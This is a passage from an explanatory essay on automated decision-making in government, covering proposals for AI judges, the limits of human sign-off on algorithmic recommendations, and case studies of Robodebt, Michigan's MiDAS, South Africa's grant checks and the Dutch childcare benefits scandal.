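The best evidence that officials are inconsistent comes from asylum and disability cases, where it is also hardest to show that a machine would be right. The Social Security Administration's inspector general interviewed 27 hearing-office employees, and 12 said that judges could read the same evidence and reach different conclusions. If experts disagree that much, an agency has no agreed set of correct answers for training or testing software.

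It could use past decisions, but those come from the judges whose inconsistency was the problem. A program trained on both Miami judges might treat every Colombian applicant the same way, somewhere between the two, without being any closer to the right answer. Software could also be consistent whichever years it was trained on, so someone would have to choose the years. Immigration judges granted asylum in 38.2% of cases in August 2024 and, according to TRAC, in 5.5% in June 2026. In fiscal years 2025 and 2026, 279 judges resigned or lost their jobs, and many who stayed denied more applications than before.

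Volokh's test doesn't require an agreed set of correct answers, but different panels would approve different machines. He accepts this and expects the choice of AI judges to remain political. Posner draws the opposite conclusion about close cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

### One program, every case

A single program could apply one panel's preferences, or one programmer's mistake, to a whole country. Volokh adds that the program would be a more valuable target than any single judge. Hackers could alter it, and a rich litigant might try thousands of versions of the same argument until one triggered a fault.

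Volokh suggests auditing the code. He also considers letting anyone run the programs, which would help outsiders find faults but also help litigants exploit them. For questions of fact, he suggests that courts could run several separately designed programs and take the majority answer. If three programs each got 5% of cases wrong and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases. But programs trained on the same old judgments would probably share many errors, and a majority vote wouldn't correct those. Testing may help more, because an auditor can give software the same case twice and change only the defendant's race, which nobody can reliably do with a human judge.

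However, somebody has to know enough law to recognise a wrong answer. Volokh acknowledges that relying on AI judges could leave far fewer people with that knowledge, and that there might one day be no retired judges to sit on the panel. He expects that enough scholars and activists would still learn the law. But they would never have had to decide a case. A government could keep some officials in practice by giving them a random sample of cases to decide without seeing the machine's answer. That would cost money and bring back some of the delay, but it would also show how often people and the machine disagree.

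## The case that human sign-off is a weak safeguard

Many agencies avoid choosing between a human decision and a machine's by having software produce a score or recommendation and an official approve it. Some scholars think this arrangement often protects the agency more than the public, because the official's signature makes the software easier to defend even though the official cannot be relied on to catch its mistakes.

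### What 41 policies ask of reviewers

Green collected 41 documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty-three are laws or bills, and ten concern the Allegheny child-welfare model or the risk scores that American criminal courts use.

Twenty of the 41 laws restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best-known is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions when the effects are significant. Twelve of these laws also let people ask for human intervention after a decision is made.

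Fourteen others stress that the official must be free to disagree with the software. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal system's likely impact is high. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines this precisely, but Green finds similar expectations in them, namely that reviewers should understand how the software works, have the authority and competence to overrule it, and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

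Legislators have kept writing such rules since Green's survey. The Social Science Research Council (2026) describes "human-in-the-loop" provisions as a significant new trend in sector-specific bills. These provisions require a person to take part in a decision that software would otherwise make.

### Why a reviewer may not help

An agency can easily get round a ban on solely automated decisions by adding an official who approves whatever the software recommends. A right to human intervention afterwards helps only people who know about it and have the means to use it, and the decision may harm them before anyone looks at the case.

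Giving the official real discretion is better in theory, but Green argues that people are bad at judging when software is wrong. In most of the experiments he cites, people reject good advice and accept bad advice. Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory, where police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

Part of the difficulty is that an agency usually adopts a tool because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to pick out its bad predictions. Green thinks finding these errors is harder than making one's own predictions. In some studies, explanations of the software's reasoning made people trust wrong answers more. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

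Green also thinks that some oversight rules contradict themselves. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, at sentencing. It required warnings to accompany the score and relied on judges to use their discretion. It then upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score is pointless if it is never allowed to change a sentence, and that a court should not let a score change sentences unless it trusts the score. This may be slightly unfair to the court, since evidence can be useful in general but make no difference in a particular case.

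### Cover for the agency

Green also objects that the promise of human review makes faulty tools look acceptable. Austria's employment service uses an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers get. The service praises the algorithm's objectivity and precision, but when critics point to the algorithm's limits, the service calls it a mere "second opinion" for staff to review.

The reviewer can also take the blame when something goes wrong. Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed how officers had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

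Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this pattern after the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame for a system she barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots with some of its usual protections off. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall alarm, so the alarm started again whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake. CNN's report led with the pilots' confusion and mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to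 replace the sensors.

Elish argues that the pilots made their mistakes after automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then required them to take over in an emergency. A caseworker who has approved a thousand sound recommendations is in a similar but milder position when the next one is wrong.

The comparison has limits. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, not about legal liability. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. The press blamed the computer after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Errors in benefits software also tend to emerge slowly, so caseworkers may be less likely to be blamed than pilots if the agency has kept records of what the software did.

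### What the reviewer is for

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticise lawmakers for listing what people and machines each do well, then adding a person to supply whatever the machine lacks. The combination can have faults that neither had alone. For instance, a slow reviewer may cancel out the software's speed, while the software's pace leaves her too little time to think. The three take no side on whether people or machines should decide, partly because they disagree with each other.

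They also find that lawmakers rarely say what the human reviewer is supposed to do, and they identify nine possible roles. The reviewer may be there to correct errors, take over if the system fails, give reasons, treat the applicant with dignity, answer for the result, slow the process down, help people use the software, or preserve a human job. In the ninth role, which they call the "stand-in", the reviewer's presence shows that somebody has done something about the risks of automation, whether or not it works. They suspect that many reviewers are now in this role.

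Nobody can tell whether a human reviewer is succeeding unless the purpose of the review is stated, because different purposes require different things. An official who explains a refusal kindly may preserve an applicant's dignity without having any power to change the result. If the purpose is to correct errors, she needs that power, along with time and information, and the agency should measure how many errors she corrects. If the purpose is to protect jobs, a rule requiring human review can succeed even if the decisions get worse.

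### Tools that review cannot repair

Even an excellent reviewer may not help if the tool predicts the wrong thing. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) criticises the use of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their futures. Bail scores and the Allegheny model are examples, but fixed rules for welfare claims are not, because they predict nothing.

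The paper identifies seven flaws that its authors think no redesign can easily remove. One is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. If a court sets higher bail because it expects a defendant to reoffend, the higher bail can make her more likely to do so. The prediction also doesn't show whether another measure would have got her to court without jailing her.

Agencies also have to predict outcomes they can measure. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but their data show who was arrested, and the two differ systematically because police focus more heavily on Black people.

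A third problem is that a tool built on data from some places can overstate risk in others. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used bail score, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, and courts there detain too many people as a result. As with DWP's message tool, when the thing being flagged is rarer, a larger share of the flags is wrong.

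Different base rates also make it impossible to treat groups equally in every respect. Suppose half of one group and a quarter of another would be rearrested if released. In both groups, a score catches 60% of these people and 60% of its flags are right. It will then wrongly flag 40% of the harmless people in the first group but only about 13% in the second. If b is the base rate, r the share of real cases caught and p the share of flags that are right, then

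share of harmless people wrongly flagged = r × b / (1 − b) × (1 − p) / p

This rises with b as long as r and p stay the same. A reviewer who opens one file at a time would never see the difference.

She could also miss inequality caused by how an agency ranks people. Moon and Guha (2026) show in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* that when an agency helps the highest-ranked category first, the ratio between two groups' chances can grow without limit as resources shrink. This can happen even if the agency treats everyone within a category alike. For example, the top category for housing might contain 80 people from one group and 20 from another, and the next category 20 and 80. With 200 homes, everybody gets one. With 100, the first group gets 80 and the second gets 20, and she may find no error in any file.

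Wang and colleagues conclude that such tools are illegitimate unless their developers can justify them. In the 2024 version of the paper, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues put the thesis differently, arguing that the tools fail on their own terms. Wang and colleagues note that Oregon withdrew a tool for choosing which families to investigate after reports of racial bias in Allegheny's tool.

The evidence for such a broad conclusion is uneven. The paper examines eight tools, chosen because they were important and well documented, and some of the evidence about them is circumstantial. Several of the tools' flaws also affect human judgment. A judge predicting who will reoffend has the same arrest records and faces the same uncertain future, so replacing the score with a judge's hunch may achieve little. It might be better to use a simple published formula, which the paper says can often match machine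 learning, or to stop basing the decision on a prediction.

### Proof before use

Green would require an agency to publish a written justification for a tool and get approval from the public or an elected body before using it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. Green would prohibit some uses, such as facial recognition by police, however accurate the tools became. Whether Green would allow other uses depends on how much discretion the decision needs and whether rigorous, open testing has shown that the tool is accurate and fair.

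| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy tool** | Software decides most or all cases | People decide, with the tool's help only if research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy tool** | People decide, with the tool's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide without the tool |

Kela's automatic child benefit probably belongs in the top left. Where officials and software work together, the agency would have to test the combination, not just the software, first with members of the public and then with its own staff, and show that decisions improved. It would then keep monitoring how staff used the tool.

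Coglianese and Lai, who want agencies to compare software with real officials, might object that Green's default leaves officials in charge when the tests are inconclusive, even if they decide badly. Green could answer that his tests would at least show how badly officials decide, which few agencies now know.

### Imperfect review or none

A reviewer who catches only some errors may still be much better than no reviewer. Crootof and colleagues cite the software that Michigan used to accuse unemployment claimants of fraud. An audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no person was involved, compared with 44% when somebody had reviewed the case. The comparison was not controlled, so the reviewed cases may have differed from the others, and 44% is still a very high error rate. But if review caused even part of the difference, it spared many people a false accusation.

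Green himself cites a study in which Allegheny staff overrode many of the model's errors, and he opposes simply removing human oversight. He disagrees with this reply mainly about what would happen without the reviewer. Suppose a fraud score would wrongly cut off 100 people a month, and reviewers would save 40 of them. If the agency would use the score anyway, the reviewers are well worth having. But if the agency adopted the score only because review was promised, and its old methods wrongly cut off 30 people a month, then the promise has led to 30 more wrongful cuts a month.

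It is hard to know how often the promise of human review leads to the use of a tool that would otherwise have been rejected. *Loomis* is good evidence for Green, because the court's approval of COMPAS depended on judges keeping their discretion. His evidence about agencies is weaker, because they point to human review when they defend a tool but might have used it anyway.

### Where the three views part

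People who want a human decision, people who would let machines decide more and people who distrust human sign-off disagree on four main points:

- **Whether the machine is more accurate.** Coglianese and Huq rest much of their case on the possibility that it is. Wang and colleagues doubt that anyone can predict people's futures well enough, while the argument from role reversal would apply even to a perfect machine.
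- **Whether reviewers catch its errors.** The moderate case for human decisions needs them to, at least when the reviewer's purpose is to correct mistakes. Green thinks they usually don't, and would make agencies prove otherwise.
- **Whether human judgement matters apart from accuracy.** Binns thinks that individual justice requires it, and Green agrees for decisions that need discretion. Huq would give a welfare applicant a right to a sound system instead. Experiments cannot settle this, though they can show whether reviewers exercise any judgement of their own.
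- **Whether people can trace errors and put them right.** Citron wants records that would let claimants challenge a mistake, and Huq relies more on audits. Elish's worry is that the search for a cause will stop at the nearest official.

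## Would human review have stopped wrongful benefit debts and cuts?

Governments in Australia, Michigan and South Africa have used software to bill people, accuse them of fraud or refuse them money with little or no human checking. All three systems mainly compared one set of records with another and applied fixed rules to the result, whereas the Dutch childcare benefits scandal also involved a risk score.

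A caseworker making phone calls could probably have prevented many of the false accusations in Michigan, because the software skipped a question that needed a human answer. In Australia and South Africa, much of the harm came from the policy itself, which staff would have been instructed to apply.

### How Robodebt calculated a debt

The Australian government ran the scheme popularly known as Robodebt from about July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The benefits depended on how much claimants earned each fortnight, which they reported themselves. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government took a claimant's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a longer period and compared the resulting fortnightly average with what the claimant had reported. If the average was higher, the claimant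 might have been overpaid.

In a simplified example, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar above A$150 that the claimant earns in that fortnight. A woman is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, claims the benefit and truthfully reports no earnings. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns A$2,000 in each of the other 13 fortnights. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

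| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned each fortnight | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| What averaging implies she earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$500 | None |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | A$75 | No claim |

The apparent overpayment is 13 × (A$500 − A$75), so she gets a bill for A$5,525 although she owes nothing.

A man who earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, claimed for the first 13 fortnights and reported no income really does owe A$5,525. His income for the year is the same as hers, so nobody could tell the two cases apart without the payslips.

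Robodebt's income averaging effectively assumed that people's earnings were stable throughout the year, Peter Whiteford writes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. That assumption is often wrong for people without standard full-time hours, and particularly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the method for the official inquiry, had warned about the flaw in 2017. His reaction at the time was "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

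### What happened to the staff checks

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer who found a mismatch could ask the employer for payslips before deciding whether there was a debt. Robodebt left the claimant to explain the mismatch. If she didn't, the department decided she owed the money. It could then take the money from her future benefits, tax refund or bank account.

This reversed the usual burden of proof, under which a government has to show that somebody owes it money. The burden was also hard to meet. The scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), and few people keep payslips from a café job they left five years ago.

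A caseworker who looked into the woman's case would have had a good chance of noticing that she started work after she stopped claiming, and one call to her employer would have confirmed it. Economic Justice Australia, which represents welfare lawyers, told a Senate inquiry that a mismatch should only ever be a "starting point" for an investigation by compliance officers, according to extracts from the Senate's report that barnoldlaw (2022) reproduces.

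But adding staff would not have been enough. According to BTW Media, the scheme began with a manual stage in 2015, moved online in 2016 and later involved more staff again. The government has since conceded that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested only on averaging, and having a member of staff handle such a debt did not make it lawful. A caseworker told to use the average whenever payslips were missing could have followed her instructions perfectly and still sent the woman a bill for A$5,525.

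iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the inquiry's description of the scheme's software as "extremely rigid", with no ability to depart from set actions.

### The warnings about Robodebt

Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the law required the government to use a person's actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 the Department of Human Services, which wanted to run the scheme, sent ministers a proposal, which mentioned advice from Social Services that the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed the proposal on 20 February.

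By 3 March the version for Cabinet stated that no legislation was needed. It didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would stay the same. The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report* (2023) found that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he never asked why the legal advice had apparently changed. Morrison said he respected the professionalism of public servants, set the direction and expected them to carry it out. The Commission thought he had received too clear a warning to rely on that approach here, though it is generally a reasonable way to run a department.

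The Commission found that by early 2017 it was apparent that the scheme was unfair, cruel and probably illegal, yet it ran for almost three more years. Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, responded to critics partly by using information about benefit recipients in the media, which the Commission called an abuse of power. The Commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

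Human review helped some people who appealed their Robodebt debts, but it didn't stop the scheme. Claimants could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body with real authority to review the debts. In numerous decisions it rejected income averaging as a basis for a debt, but the government went on averaging other people's incomes. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, asks how a review of one person's case would lead to action on the whole system. Robodebt had no reliable way of making that happen.

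An Australian commentary, The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* (2026), blames the people who chose the scheme but adds that automated data-matching made it possible. This seems right. Caseworkers applying the same unlawful rule by hand would have made the same mistake in each case, but they would have handled fewer cases, and the government would have had to pay them.

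### The government's defence of Robodebt

The government originally justified the scheme by saying that some people received money they weren't entitled to, and this was true. When the department recalculated debts without averaging, some people in the later court case owed at least as much as it had recovered from them. Others had answered a notice with their real income and received a debt based on that. A mismatch with tax records could therefore be a sensible reason to ask people about their income, as long as someone waited for their answers before deciding they owed money.

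Another defence is that the government made an honest mistake. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the first settlement in 2021, he said it should have been "obvious" that many claimants had no stable income. But he was not convinced that the government knew from the start that the scheme was unlawful. According to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021), he recalled the saying that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

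Murphy wrote this before the Royal Commission made thousands of documents public. Justice Beach, who approved the new settlement in 2026, had seen the Commission's report and thought there was a stronger case that officials had knowingly or recklessly broken the law, especially from 2017. But he was deciding whether the settlement was fair, and no court has tried the officials on that claim. Beach acknowledged that it is hard to prove.

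### Refunds and compensation

According to the Federal Court, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each.

The 2021 settlement provided A$112 million in compensation. The A$1.2 billion reported in headlines also included refunds and cancelled debts. Two members of the class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, applied to appeal in September 2024, relying on documents the Royal Commission had uncovered. The government agreed to a new settlement in September 2025, and the Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026.

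The Robodebt appeal settlement provides A$475 million in compensation. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland described it as the largest class action settlement in Australian history. Legal and administrative costs could bring the government's total to A$548.5 million, on top of the earlier A$112 million.

About 116,000 people have registered. Those who paid an unlawful debt can generally choose a fixed A$1,750 without proving further loss. People who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least what they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show the debt harmed them. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. People can also claim if the debt contributed to the death of someone close to them and they became psychiatrically ill as a result.

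The court expects the fixed payments to finish by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028. Someone the government billed in 2016 may therefore wait 12 years for full compensation, which is a good reason to check debts carefully before collecting them.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide fraud cases in October 2013. The state wanted the software to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan (2024). MiDAS compared what claimants reported with what employers reported about them. If the two conflicted, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't reply in time, the system could record a finding of fraud without anyone considering the case.

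The agency also ran old claims through the software. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* reports that a lawyer for the state told a court the agency had searched for fraud going back another six years. People who had found jobs years earlier had little reason to check for messages from the agency. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given the accused adequate notice, so they could not appeal in time.

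The formal accusation was "intentional misrepresentation", but a mismatch between two records is weak evidence of intent. An employer may have entered the wrong week, or a claimant may have misunderstood a question on the form. A caseworker could have called both of them. Because the accusation required intent, she could have cleared an innocent claimant without disobeying a policy.

MiDAS added large fines automatically, and the state seized wages and tax refunds to collect what it thought people owed. Bridge Michigan reported that one woman near Detroit declared bankruptcy and an electrician learned that he supposedly owed $13,000.

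#### What the 93% covers

Sources differ on which cases the 93% error rate covers. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) applies it to all 50,000-plus potential fraud cases between October 2013 and August 2015. But InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, like Crootof and colleagues, limits it to findings that no human had reviewed. At that point the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 findings were false and was still checking others.

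The state auditor's similar figure, 92%, is the share of appeals in which the fraud finding was not upheld. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) explains that fraud findings survived only 8% of appeals. This is a poor guide to the cases that were not appealed, because innocent people are probably more likely to appeal.

In 2017, the agency finished a full review of 62,784 fraud findings against 49,910 people. It reversed 85% of the findings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). Crootof and colleagues give a 44% error rate for findings that a person had reviewed. The two rates are hard to reconcile unless staff had reviewed very few findings, or perhaps the 85% covers only those that software made alone. On any of these figures, most of the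 findings that nobody checked were wrong.

The 44% is also discouraging, because it suggests that staff approved many false accusations even though the law gave them a good reason to reject them. A reviewer who sees only the two conflicting records, and doesn't call anybody, has no more information about the claimant's intentions than the software has.

#### The lawsuits

A federal lawsuit backed by the United Auto Workers union ended in early 2017 with an agreement that the agency would review the cases. Later that year the agency said it was refunding $20.8 million. It said it wanted people to get the benefits they were entitled to, but had to "remain vigilant against fraud", which hurts residents and employers. This doesn't explain why it punished people before asking them about the suspected fraud.

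Another case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, began in 2015 over the seizure of wages and tax refunds without due process. The state agreed in October 2022 to pay $20 million. In her office's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022), Michigan Attorney General Dana Nessel described this as fair compensation for people "harmed by this error". The state also acknowledged failing to have a person double-check the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*.

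The judge gave final approval in January 2024. According to the AI Incident Database, people qualified if they had a fraud finding from between October 2013 and August 2015 and the state had seized their wages or other assets on or after 9 March 2015. This excluded anyone whose wages the state took only in 2014, even if the accusation was wrong.

### South Africa's bank and database checks

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant relies on two automatic checks. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) looks for each applicant's name in government records on tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and identity. It also has banks report whether more than R624 went into the applicant's account that month. The grant treated any bank deposit as possible income. In *A peak behind South Africa’s digitalised grants system*, May (2026) describes documents showing that SASSA and the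 Department of Social Development pay commercial banks for the account checks. If the two checks disagree, the bank's result overrides the other.

The checks fail for different reasons. One is that government records are often out of date, so a man who lost his job a year ago may still appear to have one. In the High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable. The organisations that brought the case cited a 2021 report suggesting that SASSA wrongly rejected about 35% of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. That estimate was based on the age of the employment data, not on a review of individual refusals. A caseworker could easily correct this kind of error if someone brought in their dismissal letter.

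The bank check is harder to fix because it worked as the government intended. Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026) argue in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* that, without human review, the checks fail to capture how people with informal livelihoods live. But a reviewer bound by the government's definition of income would have had to refuse the same people.

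#### Appeals without new evidence

People whom SASSA refused could appeal to an independent tribunal within 90 days, but the regulations barred them from submitting evidence that SASSA hadn't had when they applied. The man with the dismissal letter could therefore have a person review his case, but he couldn't submit the letter.

The applicants reported that the tribunal rejected 99% of appeals and that the databases were wrong 33% of the time (Roberts, 2026). Such a high rejection rate despite these errors makes sense if the reviewers had only the records that caused the refusals. The government conceded in the High Court that the appeal process was too narrow.

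#### The High Court's ruling

Judge Leonard Twala ruled in January 2025 that income means money a person regularly receives from work, business or investments. He struck down both checks and the ban on new evidence, and said that people must be able to apply at SASSA's offices. He accepted that a programme of this size needs protection against fraud, but objected to the government using the checks to keep recipient numbers and spending down. The government estimated that 18.3 million people were eligible but had budgeted for only 10.5 million.

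If Twala is right that the government was trying to limit spending on benefits, more caseworkers would not have solved the problem. Each eligible person whose benefits they protected would have added to that spending, and the government could have responded by narrowing the caseworkers' discretion.

#### The government's defence and the appeal

The National Treasury has argued that the bank check is the most reliable proof of income available, and that without it the grant would go to people who don't need it. This argument has some force, because with both checks gone, the regulations would leave SASSA with little more than applicants' declarations and a questionnaire. The Treasury also told the High Court that ignoring gifts and loans could cost up to R60 billion a year. In its later appeal papers, it said that Twala had wrongly treated the grant as a general measure against poverty, according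 to allAfrica's *Government appeals ruling that R370 grant regulations are unconstitutional and unlawful*.

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The Treasury said that the changes the applicants wanted, including a larger grant and a higher income limit, would cost between R93 billion and R139 billion (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). Herman van Eeden, who represented SASSA, admitted that outdated records could wrongly exclude people but said that they could appeal. He said that replacing the automatic process with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis" because the system includes about 15 million people and checks them every month.

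The judges had still not ruled by 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). About 8 million people receive the grant, which the government has extended until March 2028.

Van Eeden's point is a strong argument against having a person check everybody. If each monthly check took a clerk ten minutes, 15 million checks would take 2.5 million hours, which is full-time work for almost 17,000 clerks. Twala's order would let people get help at an office and bring new evidence to an appeal without requiring a person to check everyone, so staff could spend their time on applicants who say a record is wrong. SASSA could reduce that work further by keeping a note of each correction, so the man with the dismissal letter doesn't have to bring it back every month.

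## Do caseworkers correct fraud scores?

An agency that cannot check everyone can use a risk score to choose whom its staff check. An official then looks at each flagged case before accusing anybody, which should give innocent people a protection that most of Michigan's claimants lacked. The Dutch tax office, the city of Amsterdam and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) have all used risk scores this way. It is surprisingly hard to tell whether their staff corrected the scores.

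### How many honest people stay accused

Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit and 2,000 of the claims (2%) are fraudulent. A risk score flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 10% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 1,600 fraudulent claims and 9,800 honest ones, so only about 14% of the flagged claims are fraudulent.

Staff then review all 11,400 flagged claims. The table assumes that they uphold every right flag.

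| Wrong flags that staff clear | Honest people still accused | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,800 | 14% |
| Half | 4,900 | 25% |
| 80% | 1,960 | 45% |
| 90% | 980 | 62% |

If reviewers clear half of the people wrongly flagged, they spare 4,900 people, but three quarters of those they still accuse are honest. They would have to clear about 84% of the wrongly flagged people before most of the accused were guilty. Real reviewers would also clear some fraudsters. If they cleared 80% of the wrongly flagged people and 20% of the flagged fraudsters, about 40% of the people they accused would be guilty.

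The 2% is realistic. The Department for Work and Pensions puts British benefit fraud at 2.2% (Spencer and Greenwood, *Social Security Benefits*, parliamentary question and answer, October 2026), although it usually measures fraud as a share of spending rather than of claims.

If the agency stops paying people as soon as the score flags them, all 9,800 honest claimants lose their income for a time, even if the reviewers later clear every one of them.

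### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays up to 96% of childcare costs for parents on low incomes and about a third for those on high incomes. The tax office pays in advance and calculates the final amount later, so a family may have to return some of the money.

In 2013 the tax office began using a "risk classification model" to score how likely each application was to be inaccurate. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model was partly self-learning, so it adjusted its own calculations as it processed more cases. One factor was citizenship, and applicants who weren't Dutch citizens got higher scores. If the model selected a family, the tax office suspended the family's payments and a civil servant investigated.

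The civil servant could not see which facts had produced the score. If the model flagged a Polish mother partly because of her nationality, an official who knew that might discount the flag, but the civil servant had only a high score and a file to search for faults. The mother could not help much either, because the tax office asked parents for more evidence and consistently refused to tell them what was missing.

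#### Small faults, large debts

An official who looked hard enough could often find a fault, and the rules made even small faults ruinous. A missing signature on the childcare contract or a late payment of the parents' own share was enough for the tax office to take back everything it had paid. Officials could also label parents as fraudsters, even for a minor error.

Suppose a year of childcare costs €15,000. A family on a low income might receive €14,400 and pay the remaining €600. If the contract lacks a signature, the family would have to repay the full €14,400. A rich family with the same childcare and the same unsigned contract would have to repay about €5,000.

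If the tax office had labelled parents as fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000, it recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" by default, without checking. This second label barred them from repaying in instalments. The tax office also had to seize enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its new detection methods, which gave staff another reason to uphold flags.

The human reviewers here seem to have passed the score on without correcting it and made its consequences worse. Amnesty International blames the harm partly on the model and partly on harsh rules and rigid readings of the law. A family that the tax office had picked at random would have faced the same demand for €14,400, but the model made the selection of families unfair.

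The Dutch data protection authority found further problems with how the tax office used nationality. The office should have deleted its records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities in 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for more than 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). It had also used these records in its automatic risk classification, according to Enforcement Tracker, and the authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million. In 2022 the authority fined the tax office another €3.7 million over a separate fraud blacklist of 270,000 people. AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports the authority's chairman as saying that for more than six years the tax office had often wrongly labelled people as fraudsters.

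The Dutch tax office wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Some lost their jobs or homes, and some marriages broke up. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

#### Redress so far

The government offered victims a fixed €30,000, or more if their losses were greater. Amnesty International objected that a fixed amount ignored individual circumstances and did not compensate people for the discrimination.

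Compensation may also have gone to many parents who were not victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports on an investigation by the newspaper NRC, in which seven people who had worked closely on the assessments said the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. At €30,000 each, that would come to €600 million. The ministry did not expressly deny the claim, but said nobody could reach a sound conclusion without reassessing every file. It does not plan to ask for the money back.

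These are also false positives, though far less harsh than the original accusations. According to NRC, they still delayed help for the real victims, and senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings about these errors.

By the end of 2025 the government had completed nearly all its full assessments of individual parents, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). Parents who want further damages can now list their losses on a government website, or tell their story to a foundation called SGH, which then sets an amount. The website can produce an offer within a month and SGH takes about three times as long. Four out of five parents still choose SGH, perhaps because they would rather talk to someone after years of asking officials for an explanation.

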